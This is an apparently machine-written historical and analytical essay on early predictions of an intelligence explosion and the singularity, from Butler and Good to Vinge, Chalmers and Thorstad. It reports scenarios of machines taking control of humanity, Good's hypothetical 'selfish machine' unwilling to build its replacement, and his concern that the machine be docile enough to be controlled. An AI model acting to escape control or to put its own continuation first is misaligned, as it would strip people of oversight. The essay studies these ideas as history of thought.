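# Early predictions of an intelligence explosion and of machine intelligence as a break in history

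## The first people to foresee smarter-than-human machines, and what they claimed

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by each generation of machines helping to design a better one. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the best-known statement of the idea in 1965. In 1983 and again in 1993, the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that the creation of superhuman intelligence, meaning intelligence well above that of the ablest people in nearly every intellectual task, would end the human era. He called that event the Singularity. Writers have combined the two ideas ever since, usually adding the older observation that technology as a whole is speeding up, but each of these three claims needs its own argument.

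### From Butler to Vinge

The idea that machines might overtake people is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later famous for the novel *Erewhon*. He applied the theory of evolution, then less than four years in print, to machinery. Butler argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them, and that this shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. In doing so, he wrote, we are "creating our own successors". He predicted that "in the course of ages" people would find themselves the inferior race, and that machines would keep them much as people keep horses and dogs.

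Butler's letter is partly a joke. In a footnote he treats the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a vestigial organ, and he ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. But his reasoning is specific enough to compare with later predictions. He noticed that machines already helped to make other machines, but thought they would need people's help to reproduce until they developed reproductive organs of a kind hardly anyone could yet imagine. He did not suggest that the machines' intelligence would speed up their development.

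Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid the foundations of computer science, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. Turing thought that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. He described machines that improve by learning, but did not argue that they would design their successors.

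The word "singularity" enters this history through a conversation between John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-American mathematician who had worked with him on the atomic bomb. In a tribute published in 1958, the year after von Neumann's death, Ulam recalled that they had discussed the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009) cites Ulam's sentence alongside Good's argument as an early example of the idea.

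Ulam's recollection of von Neumann's remark is a single sentence and does not mention intelligent machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted it and observed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman minds. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* also notes that von Neumann's use of the term did not imply superhuman intelligence. Von Neumann came closer to Good's idea in his work on self-reproducing automata, which appeared in print only in 1966. There he argued that above a critical size the building of machines by machines could "become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. Ulam's sentence does not connect the singularity to this kind of feedback.

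Good linked feedback to intelligence in a short 1962 piece and again in the 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

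Vinge focused on how the future looks from the present rather than on the machines themselves. In a short 1983 article in *Omni*, he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and in his 1993 essay he described "a point where our old models must be discarded". Later writers often credit Vinge with coining the term "singularity". Ulam had used it in print twenty-five years before the *Omni* article, but Vinge made superhuman intelligence essential to its meaning.

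### Three kinds of growth

Most of these writers said something about speed, but it is hard to distinguish between kinds of speed in everyday language. For example, if the yearly output of all the world's laboratories starts at 1 and reaches 2 after ten years, those two measurements are consistent with very different futures.

| Year | Steady growth: adds 1 every ten years | Exponential growth: doubles every ten years | Faster than exponential: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
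| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 3.48 | 10 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.73 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.99 | 3.97 | 200 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | no value |

The columns differ in their annual percentage growth rate. Under steady growth, the rate falls from 10% at the start to about 3% at the end, because the same amount is added each year to a larger total. Under exponential growth, it stays at about 7%. In the last column, it rises from 5% at the start to 100% by year 19.

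The value in the bottom row is missing because the doublings in that column take 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on. However many of these are added up, the total never passes 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20. A date at which a growth equation reaches infinity is called a vertical limit, or in mathematics a finite-time singularity. Exponential growth has no such date, because although it eventually passes any given number, its value is always finite. An exponential curve can look almost vertical on a chart, but the point where it seems to shoot upward moves later when the chart is redrawn with a longer time axis.

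Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. If successive doublings take 10 years, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, each is shorter than the last, but the total time grows without bound, so the quantity never becomes infinite. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, describes growth of this kind. In Sandberg's overview, one exponent in a simple growth equation determines whether growth is exponential or becomes infinite in a finite time, and the dispute over its value concerns economics as much as computing.

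Sandberg lists infinite progress as one of nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, but adds that few writers, if any, find it plausible. An equation that reaches infinity at a finite date can fit the data for a while, then fail as the date approaches because a factor it omits becomes important. Sandberg complains that people have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they assume the word must imply a mathematical infinity. Ulam's phrase, "essential singularity," does not require one, because in mathematics it means a point near which a function approaches no single value, not even infinity. Nobody can now say whether von Neumann meant the technical sense, but Vinge later explained the term similarly, as a place where some regularity breaks down and nothing need become infinite.

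### Bostrom's division and Yudkowsky's schools

By the late 1990s the word covered so much that people arguing about it were often arguing about different things. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people, Good among them, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and two weeks of open debate by email followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's contribution was to separate three things that "the singularity" might refer to:

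- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Verticality: a point in time at which "the speed of technological development becomes extremely great".
- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which "we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Very rapid exponential growth would satisfy the definition of verticality, which does not require a vertical limit despite its name. Unpredictability is much more demanding than it may look, because it rules out any knowledge of the later world rather than just making forecasts less reliable.

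Bostrom then considered the case in which Superintelligence and Verticality came true but Unpredictability did not. He asked whether people should say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

Vinge's replies partly clarified his position. In a message that Hanson quoted during the 1998 debate, Vinge called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) reduced the thesis to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is much milder than Bostrom's Unpredictability,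 and milder than some of Vinge's own language in 1993. When pressed, Vinge defended something weaker than the view that nothing at all can be known about the world after superintelligence.

Nine years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the same material by the arguments behind it. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), he attributed to each school a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

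The school of accelerating change, whose leading advocate is Kurzweil, argues that because technology helps create more technology, the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In the strong form of this view, change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, that forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the event horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and that a future shaped by better minds will differ in kind, not just in its technology. Its strong claim is also that a person would have to be as intelligent as such a mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, a person would have to play chess at its level.

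Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core idea is a feedback loop, also called recursive self-improvement, in which intelligence produces technology that raises intelligence. The school's strong claim is about how well this loop sustains itself. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows when each fission sets off more than one other on average. If each improvement in intelligence leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, intelligence surges far past the human level before physical limits stop it. If each leads to fewer than one, the feedback still exists but dies away. It is therefore easy to establish that there is feedback, but that does not settle whether there would be an explosion.

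In Yudkowsky's view, the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who asserts all the strong claims at once has probably not worked out any of them. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim because it predicts what supposedly unpredictable minds will achieve. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because machines that think at the speed of transistors would not advance at the pace of human engineers.

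The two classifications only partly overlap, because Bostrom's terms describe what would happen, while Yudkowsky's schools mostly explain why. Verticality might result from a general acceleration of technology or from machines that redesign themselves, and evidence of a general acceleration would not show that such machines could bring it about. Superintelligence is not a separate school in Yudkowsky's list, because both the event horizon and the intelligence explosion assume it.

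### Holding one claim without the others

The claims are logically separate, and some early writers made one without the others. Butler expected superior machines but thought they would take ages to arrive. He also readily predicted life under them, saying they would be calm, free of envy, and kind to their human dependants. He therefore claimed Superintelligence without Verticality or Unpredictability. In the conversation that Ulam reported, technology accelerates but no superhuman mind appears. Someone who already thinks long-range social forecasting is hopeless can accept something close to Unpredictability without believing anything in particular about machines.

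Sandberg describes a simple model in which machines overtake people without any acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low starting point. People are bad at noticing differences among minds far below their own, so for a long time they see little progress. When machines reach the narrow range in which humans differ from one another, progress seems to leap, and observers might well report an explosion. The model makes the large assumption that intelligence can be placed on a single scale, but it shows that surprise at a machine's sudden ability is weak evidence of feedback.

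The claims also differ in timing. Hanson remarked in 1998 that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman AI may well appear if humanity's descendants keep improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge's thesis was radical because it proposed that such minds would appear within decades and then transform the world within a few years.

A fourth claim is that the arrival of superhuman intelligence would end one period of history and begin another, as the appearance of humans did. Neither list includes this claim under its own name. Vinge expected "change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". Sandberg records a related meaning, "phase transition", which is a shift to new forms of organisation, such as artificial minds succeeding humanity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that the growth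 of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

The last step, from rapid growth to a break in history, needs a separate argument. A quantity can grow rapidly while most of life goes on as before, as the number of transistors did for decades. A break also does not have to be quick. Vinge's own comparison was to the rise of humankind, which divided the history of life on Earth into a before and an after but took hundreds of thousands of years.

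## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War, where they discussed intelligent machines. When Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, he cited three of his earlier pieces, from 1951, 1959 and 1962. They contain reasoning that the famous 1965 passage leaves out, including most of his doubts.

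### From self-programming to the "baby Newton"

The 1951 piece is a review of a textbook on computing machines, published in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. Good considered when a machine would go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being the person's superior. He thought this would probably happen once the machine could do its own programming. He did not pursue the idea, because such speculation would not have suited the book's matter-of-fact style. He described only a single machine passing this threshold and did not mention a better successor.

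*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) added the idea of a machine that designs its own successor. The text comes from a lecture to IBM researchers, mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Near the end, Good supposed that someone had built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, and had put it to work designing a better one. At this point, he wrote, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur", and people could hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

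Good also expected the change to be sudden, because an artificial brain would probably be of little use until it was near some critical size. There would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers because they would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

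Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), described a route to the first machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years passed in human form. Good inferred that most of the difficulty lies in reaching the level of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts at all. From there he proposed the following steps:

1. Build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
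2. Build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense.
3. Spend a further small percentage to reach "the baby Newton and better".
4. Educate this machine, explain to it how it is built, and have it design a successor that is larger and much cheaper for its size.

The word "latent" matters because Good expected the machine to learn much as a child does, from demonstration, reward and punishment, and later from conversation. His inference from evolution is rough, since the time that blind natural selection needed for each stage is weak evidence of how hard the stage would be for engineers. But the argument needs something like his easy third step, because machines that stalled at the level of an average person would be no better at design than the people who built them.

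In a note, Good defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Science would meet this definition if it jumped to a much higher speed and stayed there, even if its growth did not keep accelerating or approach a vertical limit. In 1962, Good described an explosion in science, with medicine and other fields making "giant strides every month". He first applied the word to intelligence itself in 1965.

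Good raised several doubts about this argument. One was that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines would then be very useful for retrieving information and could write music and poetry quickly, but most of it would lack inspiration by the standards of gifted people. In that case, the main hope for an intelligence explosion would be to breed men and women of genius, who might also find a way past the machines' ceiling. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

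A very large brain might also be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large. That would explain why people in general are not much more intelligent than they are, but Good preferred other explanations. For example, the human head may be about as large as it can be without making a person top-heavy, a limit that would not apply to a machine.

Finally, a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. Good suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. An editor of the volume added in brackets after the essay that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research. The same doubt appears in much of the later criticism of Good.

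### The 1965 passage

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with a sentence that later writers usually omit: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good did not defend this claim at length, but later in the paper he wrote that the machine would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely" and might solve problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those it caused itself.

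Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to learn by reinforcement. Most of the paper is about the brain. It develops a theory of how groups of neurons store and recall meaning, because Good thought designers would need to understand more about human thought. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

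Good's argument takes up one paragraph. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine could design machines better than people can, so "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

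Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine "at double the cost". He cited an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and valued the ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he said "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

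### What "unquestionably" covers

With the unstated steps written in, Good's argument looks like this:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. It can also design a machine better than itself, and each successor can do the same.
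5. The machines will do so, in steps large enough and quick enough to leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two. Good then skipped the last two steps and wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. He had made the same omission in 1959, when he wrote that an explosion would "clearly" occur once a machine was designing machines, and in 1962, when he wrote that it would "unquestionably" occur.

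The fourth step is not obvious, because a machine that can design better than any person might still be unable to design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers defended this step in *The Singularity*, his 2010 reconstruction of Good's argument. People designed the first machine, so if it can improve on anything people can design, it can improve on itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to each machine after that.

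Even this repair has a weak point, because Good compared the machine with any one person, and advanced machines are designed by many people. A machine might surpass every individual and still fall short of the thousands of people who built it, with all their tools and records. Good had given part of an answer in the 1962 essay, where he expected machines to communicate so closely that many could act as one, whereas human committees must rely on "the slow medium of speech".

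The fifth step contains three claims: that the machines will be willing to build successors, that nothing outside them will delay them, and that the gains will not shrink. Good addressed the possibility that a machine might be unwilling, and in 1959 he gave a reason to expect a quick transition. He did not address whether the gains would shrink.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers distinguished three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

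1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination or a deliberate ban. Good's selfish machine would be a defeater, while a machine that tried to design a better one and could not would be a counterexample.

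Chalmers defended the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely. He also argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to do it much faster. The objection to this second argument is that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of this objection.

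The extension premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses, and copying a brain more exactly does not produce anything cleverer than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are different, because people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm after it first works. This argument resembles Good's "double the cost" claim but does not specify a price.

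The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the premise requires only a small extension past the human level. An opponent would have to hold that humans happen to be at or near a peak in intelligence, with no easy path upwards. Chalmers could not rule this out but saw little reason to believe it.

Good's fifth step, the amplification premise, needs an assumption missing from his argument. Chalmers stated it as the proportionality thesis, which says that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. Without it, an endless series of improvements might add up to only a small gain. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, the next improves on it by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever 22% more intelligent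 than the original designers. If every step is 10% instead, the forty-ninth machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as they are.

McDermott made the same point about shrinking steps. Chalmers answered that he had defined the series so that each machine exceeds its creator by at least a fixed amount. That answers the arithmetical objection, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that a step of that size is always available. Chalmers also noted that it would be enough for the thesis to hold for one type of system that people could build, over perhaps a hundred steps.

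### Whether intelligence is one thing that can grow

Percentages like these assume that intelligence is a quantity. Chalmers admitted that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restated it without the word "intelligence". He assumed that some ability, such as programming, raises the ability to create systems with still more of it, and that another ability people care about, such as a kind of reasoning, rises with it. If people can then build a system that programs better than they do, both abilities will explode. How many other abilities would rise with them is an open question, but Chalmers thought the ability to do science was more likely to rise than the ability to be happy.

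The computer scientist Marcus Hutter accepted nearly all of Chalmers's analysis but doubted that it described anything definite. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a society of software minds whose computers keep getting faster. If everything in that society speeds up uniformly, its members notice nothing, because their surroundings speed up along with their thoughts. For a while, people outside can record events and study them in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. Eventually the society may look to them like random noise, as perfectly compressed data does. Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

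His distinction between speed and intelligence is sound, but it barely weakens Good's conclusion. A machine that did a century of ordinary design work in an afternoon would far outpace human designers, even if it had no ideas that they couldn't have had themselves.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, rejected the idea of general intelligence in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always fitted to particular kinds of problem, based partly on the mathematical result that no problem-solving method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. One participant in the online discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* accepted the result but pointed out that it matters only where all data are equally likely. That is not true of the physical universe, and a machine needs to outperform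 people only there. This answers the mathematical point, but Chollet had a stronger objection.

### Brains, tools and civilisation

Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's own summary of the essay, which describes the brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Chollet thinks the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence, and that most of this intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation. If so, a better brain on its own would not be a proportionately better designer, and Good's third step would be much weaker than it looks.

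In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using things such as tools. Human intelligence changed little as people went from stone tools to computers, but techne did change, and machine design surely depends on it.

Yudkowsky replied to Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had accused believers in an intelligence explosion of treating intelligence as an almost supernatural power over the environment. Yudkowsky answered that this was a good description of a human being from a chimpanzee's point of view. He added that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked like magic to people in 1517.

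The chimpanzee is the better example, because chimpanzees could not have built civilisation however favourable their surroundings. Brains therefore matter a great deal at some point on the scale. The comparison with 1517 rather supports Chollet, since people's brains have hardly changed in five centuries. Neither example shows whether further gains above the human level would bring similar rewards.

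Chollet also expected progress to stay linear. According to Mind Matters (2018), he thought human intelligence would keep rising with civilisation and AI, but at a steady pace, as he believed scientific achievements do. Yudkowsky pointed to AI systems that play the board game Go, which had recently improved very quickly without redesigning themselves. Their progress shows that a machine's ability can jump. But Chollet thought the outside world was the bottleneck, and a Go program avoids it by playing millions of games against itself inside a computer.

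### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He argues against the claim that their intelligence would keep growing until they were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's thin evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers suggested that a 10% gain in relevant abilities would probably lead to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. He supported this by comparing Turing with an average person: a relatively small difference in ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot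 show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

These criticisms are fair. They leave the proportionality thesis unsupported without showing that it is false, but Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow.

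One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In chip research, for example, each unit of effort became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Machjne researchers would face the same problem. Thorstad concedes that some models of explosive growth already include this effect. An explosion then depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty, and judging that requires measurements that neither Good nor Chalmers had.

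Bottlenecks could also limit an intelligence explosion. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of a task without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole task gets at most ten times faster. Making better computers involves mining, building factories and generating power, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times faster overnight. A tenfold speedup would still be a large change, and it might well count as explosive by Good's 1962 definition.

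Physical limits must also stop growth eventually, as they do when transistors approach the size of atoms. Hutter agrees that the laws of physics probably rule out a literal infinity, but he observes that present computers are so far from the physical limits that a process that reached them would still transform the world. Physical limits are therefore a poor argument against growth well past the human level.

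Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became roughly 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

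The choice of scale, which worried Chalmers, matters when measuring progress in chess and Go. Ratings in both games use the Elo system, in which every 400 points of advantage multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same record can look like slow or rapid progress depending on the measure, and it is not clear which measure better tracks the ability to design machines.

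Thorstad's objections rest on the claim that growth on this scale would be extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. He does not say that an explosion is impossible. His case is strong against anyone who finds the conclusion as obvious as Good did. It is weaker against the view that machines might speed up science tenfold before the pace levels off, which would be enough for the explosion Good described in 1962.

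### The docile machine and Good's change of mind

People who quote Good's paragraph often leave out the proviso that the machine be docile, as Chalmers did in 2010. The omission makes the "last invention" sound like a promise. Good's full claim is that people will need the machine itself to tell them how to control it, and that they can stop inventing only if it is willing to do so.

Good was concerned from the start with how to control such machines. In the 1959 lecture he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he wanted the United Nations to control a single machine, sooner or later. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. Good (1970), in *Some future social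 repercussions of computers*, again stressed both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, and suggested founding an association to address the dangers.

Vinge later wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. This criticism is slightly unfair to Good, who had written of extermination and of a human race that might "become redundant". But Good treated the danger as a problem people could manage, and he thought going without the machine would be more dangerous than building it.

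Late in life Good seems to have reversed that judgement. The evidence comes from a short biography he wrote about himself in the third person and submitted in 1998, when he received a Computer Pioneer Award from the IEEE Computer Society. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat visited Good's friends in Virginia after Good died in 2009. He reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave him a copy of the biography.

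In it Good described the opening sentence of the 1965 paper as his words during the Cold War and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". His reason was that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he thought "we are lemmings".

Pendleton had told Barrat that Good changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and Barrat calls the change a U-turn. In the passage Barrat prints, Good expects ultraintelligent machines to do great harm, where he had once expected great benefit, but he does not withdraw his argument that machines would design better machines.

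## Vernor Vinge's claim that the human era would end

Good's hopes depended on the machine being docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, accepted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but did not believe the machine would be docile. He concluded that superhuman intelligence would end the period in which people decide what happens on Earth, and that nobody could prevent this if it was technically possible.

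### The 1983 column and the 1993 paper

Vinge recalled in 2001 that he had the idea on a scientific panel in 1982. He thought that if machines ever matched human intelligence, the creative impetus would soon stop coming from people, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable. In a column of about 900 words in *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own". He added that the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, who needed a nuclear war to hold back progress if they wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead.

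Ten years later, in March 1993, Vinge gave the full argument at a symposium held by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *The coming technological singularity* opens with the prediction that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if such an intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

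The end of the human era need not mean extinction. In a remark to the writer Kevin Kelly that Elon University reprints, Vinge called his vision "very narrow". He argued that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, it is only a small leap to machines smarter than anyone, and that the closest analogy is the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. Other animals survived that rise, but their fate depended more and more on people.

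Chalmers later defended the "small leap" as his extension premise. Vinge gave little argument for it. He wrote that if machines could equal people, there was "little doubt" that someone could build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards.

### Four routes and one trend

Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce superhuman intelligence:

- Artificial intelligence: someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
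- Networks: a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces: the link between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biology: researchers find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, added the possibility that "fine-grained" systems, which spread computing across many small parts, would succeed.

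Vinge gave the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but by his own account the routes were not independent. He thought that AI, networks and interfaces all depended largely on better computer hardware. In notes added to the essay in 2003, printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he wrote that biology depended on it too, though indirectly. Four independent routes, each with an even chance of success, would give a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. If every route needs better hardware, and hardware progress has an even chance of stalling, that chance is at most 50%, however many routes there are.

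Vinge based his date on hardware because its progress had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. He thought it was probably foolish to expect computers to match human intelligence until they were as powerful as a human brain. He saw only a far-fetched possibility that a weaker computer could do it by running very slowly.

Vinge described a workshop, held by the computer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, where participants disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain's power. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than usually assumed, which could mean computers were short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every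 two years, making up a factor of a thousand would take about 20 years, and a factor of ten billion about 66.

Vinge thought the larger shortfall would do more than delay the event. Designing more complicated chips requires more automation, so if machines did not become clever enough to help, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s. People would enjoy a golden age of very powerful but unthinking computers, and progress would end. The steady improvement in hardware was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, because whether it continued depended partly on the growth in machine ability that Vinge was using it to predict.

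Vinge expected the software for thinking machines to take many false starts, so that they would arrive only when hardware had gone well past the brain. By 2003 he considered the strongest argument against the Singularity to be that people might have all the computing power they needed and never learn to organise it. He expressed this worry in a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each doubling of hardware would then add a fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware would yield only linear growth in ability, much like the pattern Thorstad reports for chess and Go.

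### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that change would be very rapid. Animals can adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works. In natural selection the world "acts as its own simulator", as he put it, because animals have to live with a new design to test it, and the failures die. People can imagine the results of an action and drop a bad idea within seconds, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would bring a future as radically different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

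Vinge's analogy leaves out how slowly the human advantage appeared. People could already imagine consequences during the very long period when their best tools were made of stone. Change sped up after they began to farm, write and do science, so the speed of individual thought cannot fully explain the advantage. Simulation also works only where the simulator knows enough about the world. A chemist who cannot calculate how a substance will behave has to run the experiment, and thinking faster does not make the reaction finish sooner. The analogy is most persuasive in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a mind can test most ideas without waiting for anything outside a computer.

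Vinge thought speed was the less important difference. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that simply runs faster. In his example, the mind runs a million times faster than the people around it, so it experiences a year in about 32 seconds of their time. He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own.

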